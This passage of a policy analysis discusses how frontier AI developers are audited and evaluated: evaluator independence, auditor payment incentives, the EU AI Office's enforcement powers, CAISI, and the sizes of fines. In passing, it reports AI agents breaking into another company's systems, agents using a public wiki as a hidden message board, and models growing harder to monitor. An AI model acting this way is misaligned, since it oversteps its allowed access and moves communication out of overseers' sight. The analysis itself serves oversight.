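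In such a small field, an evaluator's independence also depends on its staff's personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, METR might have to withdraw altogether. Under Anthropic's own criteria, which cover money and operations, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. Applying the accountants' rules strictly would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. A more practical rule would exclude individuals with close ties from particular assessments and require the evaluator to publish the ties that remain.

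Access alone isn't enough. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. If two competent teams would reach different verdicts from the same records, the verdict depends mainly on which team the company chose.

### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor checks a company against a standard and reports whether it complies. According to the Governor of California's summary of two new state laws, SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, which judge a model's safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A verification organisation might therefore find that a model is too dangerous, while an auditor might find that its developer skipped a legally required test. Neither law requires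 frontier developers to undergo such checks, although the Governor's November recommendations would.

Developers will probably pay for their own audits. The Governor's summary mentions no public fund for them, and companies in most industries pay their own auditors. The six signatories of the White House Accord are also hiring their own auditors, with a deadline of 31 December. If developers pay, an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client.

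The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the main limit on particles in the air. The researchers had someone else repeat the measurements and found that 59% did.

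For about half of the factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ending direct payment.

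Credit ratings provide a cleaner comparison. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

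Evidence from financial auditing is more reassuring. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied struggling American companies and found that auditors who earned higher fees were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. The researchers suggest that fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the wish to please the client. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its work for Enron.

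AI auditors would have weaker reasons to be honest than accountants do. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but a specialist in frontier AI might have only five. Accountants also work to detailed standards, so a court can later establish what they should have noticed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but has no agreed standard for certifying that a model is aligned.

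Illinois addresses part of the problem by banning fees that depend on the result. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger approach, in which the state assigns auditors, pays them from a levy on developers and has a second team recheck some of the work. New York already charges large developers for the cost of its new AI office, so California could collect the levy the same way.

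### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office became the most powerful checker of frontier developers on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four articles of the AI Act that it can use:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give access.
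3. Under Article 93, it can order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for unsafe conduct, and also for giving a misleading or incomplete answer, ignoring an order or refusing access to a model, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. This gives the information requests some force, because a company that sends a vague reply risks a fine.

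Officials can demand much wider access than an ordinary customer has. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows them to ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They can also tell the developer to turn off any logging that would record what the officials do. In an emergency, if the Commission has found an apparent breach, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A developer that faces a fine gets at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings.

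The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers held in reserve. Starting with discussions is sensible when the office needs companies' help to understand their systems. It also reflects the office's limited staff, since its 36-person evaluation unit must cover every general-purpose model on the European market.

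The AI Office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also hire outside evaluators, but must consider any contracts those evaluators have had with an AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have agreements with developers, so they might struggle to qualify as independent. The AI Office is also asking experts for advice on evaluators placed inside companies, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

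The first formal requests went out on 24 August under the heading "Simple request for information", reports Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer who represents AI providers. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Many of the questions were about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their safety practices, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported after interviewing Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. The Commission asked them:

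- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first to receive requests, since Virkkunen said the Commission was already in close contact with some developers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October, citing Euronews, that they received requests later. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.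 By late November it had announced no fine or corrective order.

The new powers may have influenced companies before anyone used them. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic, under pressure to let EU institutions examine Mythos, declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. By 10 September the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay. Nobody has shown that the powers caused the change, but the companies knew that complying with the next request might be compulsory.

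OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed the filing on 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident, but its spokesman would not say when it had received the report. The date matters because the Act doesn't allow undue delay in reporting, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks.

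The AI Office may have no authority over the summer's break-ins. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the break-ins. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test lost its protection once the agents entered another company's systems. But the drafters probably meant deliberate trials, and no court has ruled on this. If the lawyers are right, the EU can demand as much access to a finished model as an employee has, but has little power over the stage at which the 2026 incidents occurred.

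In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the signatories ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want officials to be able to verify what developers declare, such as how much compute they used. Verification is the more urgent need, because officials who can't tell whether an answer is true will find it hard to use any of their other powers.

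### The American testing body

In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has skilled testers and can draw on colleagues across government with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But it depends on voluntary agreements and cannot demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release.

CAISI's testers can still be useful when a company wants to know about a fault. In 2025 they found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI would be in a much weaker position if a repair took three months and a competitor was about to release a better model.

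It also answers to an administration that wants American companies to win the AI race and has at different times held back their models and opposed regulating them. The European Commission faces political pressure too, including from Washington. A statute specifying when officials must test and publish would protect either body better than the good intentions of whoever is in charge.

### What a fine amounts to

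The maximum penalties vary greatly between laws. The last column shows how long a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day, would take to earn each one.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 10 or 32 minutes |
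| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Under 2 seconds |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Usually nothing for a first deceptive practice, then just over $50,000 for each breach of an order | About 30 seconds |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won, about $20,000 | 13 seconds |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | 5 hours for a first violation, if compute cost $300 million |
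| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, proposed in 2026 | $250,000 per violation per day | Under 3 minutes for each day |

A bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*.

For the company in the example, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, equal to 1,500 maximum penalties under SB 53. Suppose a safety test would delay a release by a week and cost $35 million in sales. Skipping the test would leave the company $34 million better off even if it were certain to pay SB 53's maximum for one violation. Under the EU's maximum, skipping the test would lose money on average if the chance of paying the fine were above about 2.3%. But the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and will rarely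 impose the maximum. If the likely fine were a tenth as large, the company would need to expect about a 23% chance of paying it, which such a small evaluation unit would struggle to achieve.

The €15 million alternative raises the maximum fine only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15% of that amount in Europe, while SB 53 would exempt it from civil penalties. European officials must keep fines proportionate, so the start-up would probably pay much less.

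Losing a market can cost more than a fine. If the company in the example earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, 60 days without any sales there would cost it about $1.6 billion. An order against one model would cost less but, unlike a fine alone, it would stop the conduct that worried officials. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

### Secrecy, security and outside access

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see, since stolen weights or a detailed account of a containment flaw could help an attacker. Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026), a security update from the nonprofit, describes how attackers stole a key to its account for using public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated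 both cases as near misses and spent more on security.

These incidents show that access should be designed carefully, but they are a poor reason to refuse it. METR's six people at Anthropic use the company's own laptops, so the evidence can stay on Anthropic's systems, and they add little to the risk from employees who already have similar access. The risk rises when an evaluator copies sensitive material to its own servers, but most checks don't require that. For example, an inspector checking whether a company monitored its training runs needs to read the logs and question the engineers, but doesn't need a copy of the weights.

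The European Commission can switch off a developer's logging so that the company can't see which questions officials ask and train its next model to answer them well. But the logs also help the company detect theft, and without them, an attacker who took over an official's account would be much harder to notice. The Commission may use this power only as far as an evaluation requires. Officials could reduce the risk further by testing a separate copy of the model inside the developer's security perimeter and keeping their own log.

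Commercial secrets deserve less protection than model weights or weapons advice, because disclosing them harms the company's profits rather than the public. Anthropic's redactions in November are hard to classify, because evidence about how to speed up AI research is a trade secret that could also make the AI race more dangerous. Cotra argues that society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements whose basis it can't see. Her argument is strongest for test methods and results, which other researchers need to find mistakes, and weaker for training details that a competitor could copy.

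Someone other than the developer should decide which of these categories a passage belongs to. METR may say it considers a redaction unjustified, but it cannot restore the text. Under SB 53, no official has to read the unredacted copies that companies keep. An office that received both the redacted and unredacted versions could order a company to publish a passage the company had removed only to avoid embarrassment.
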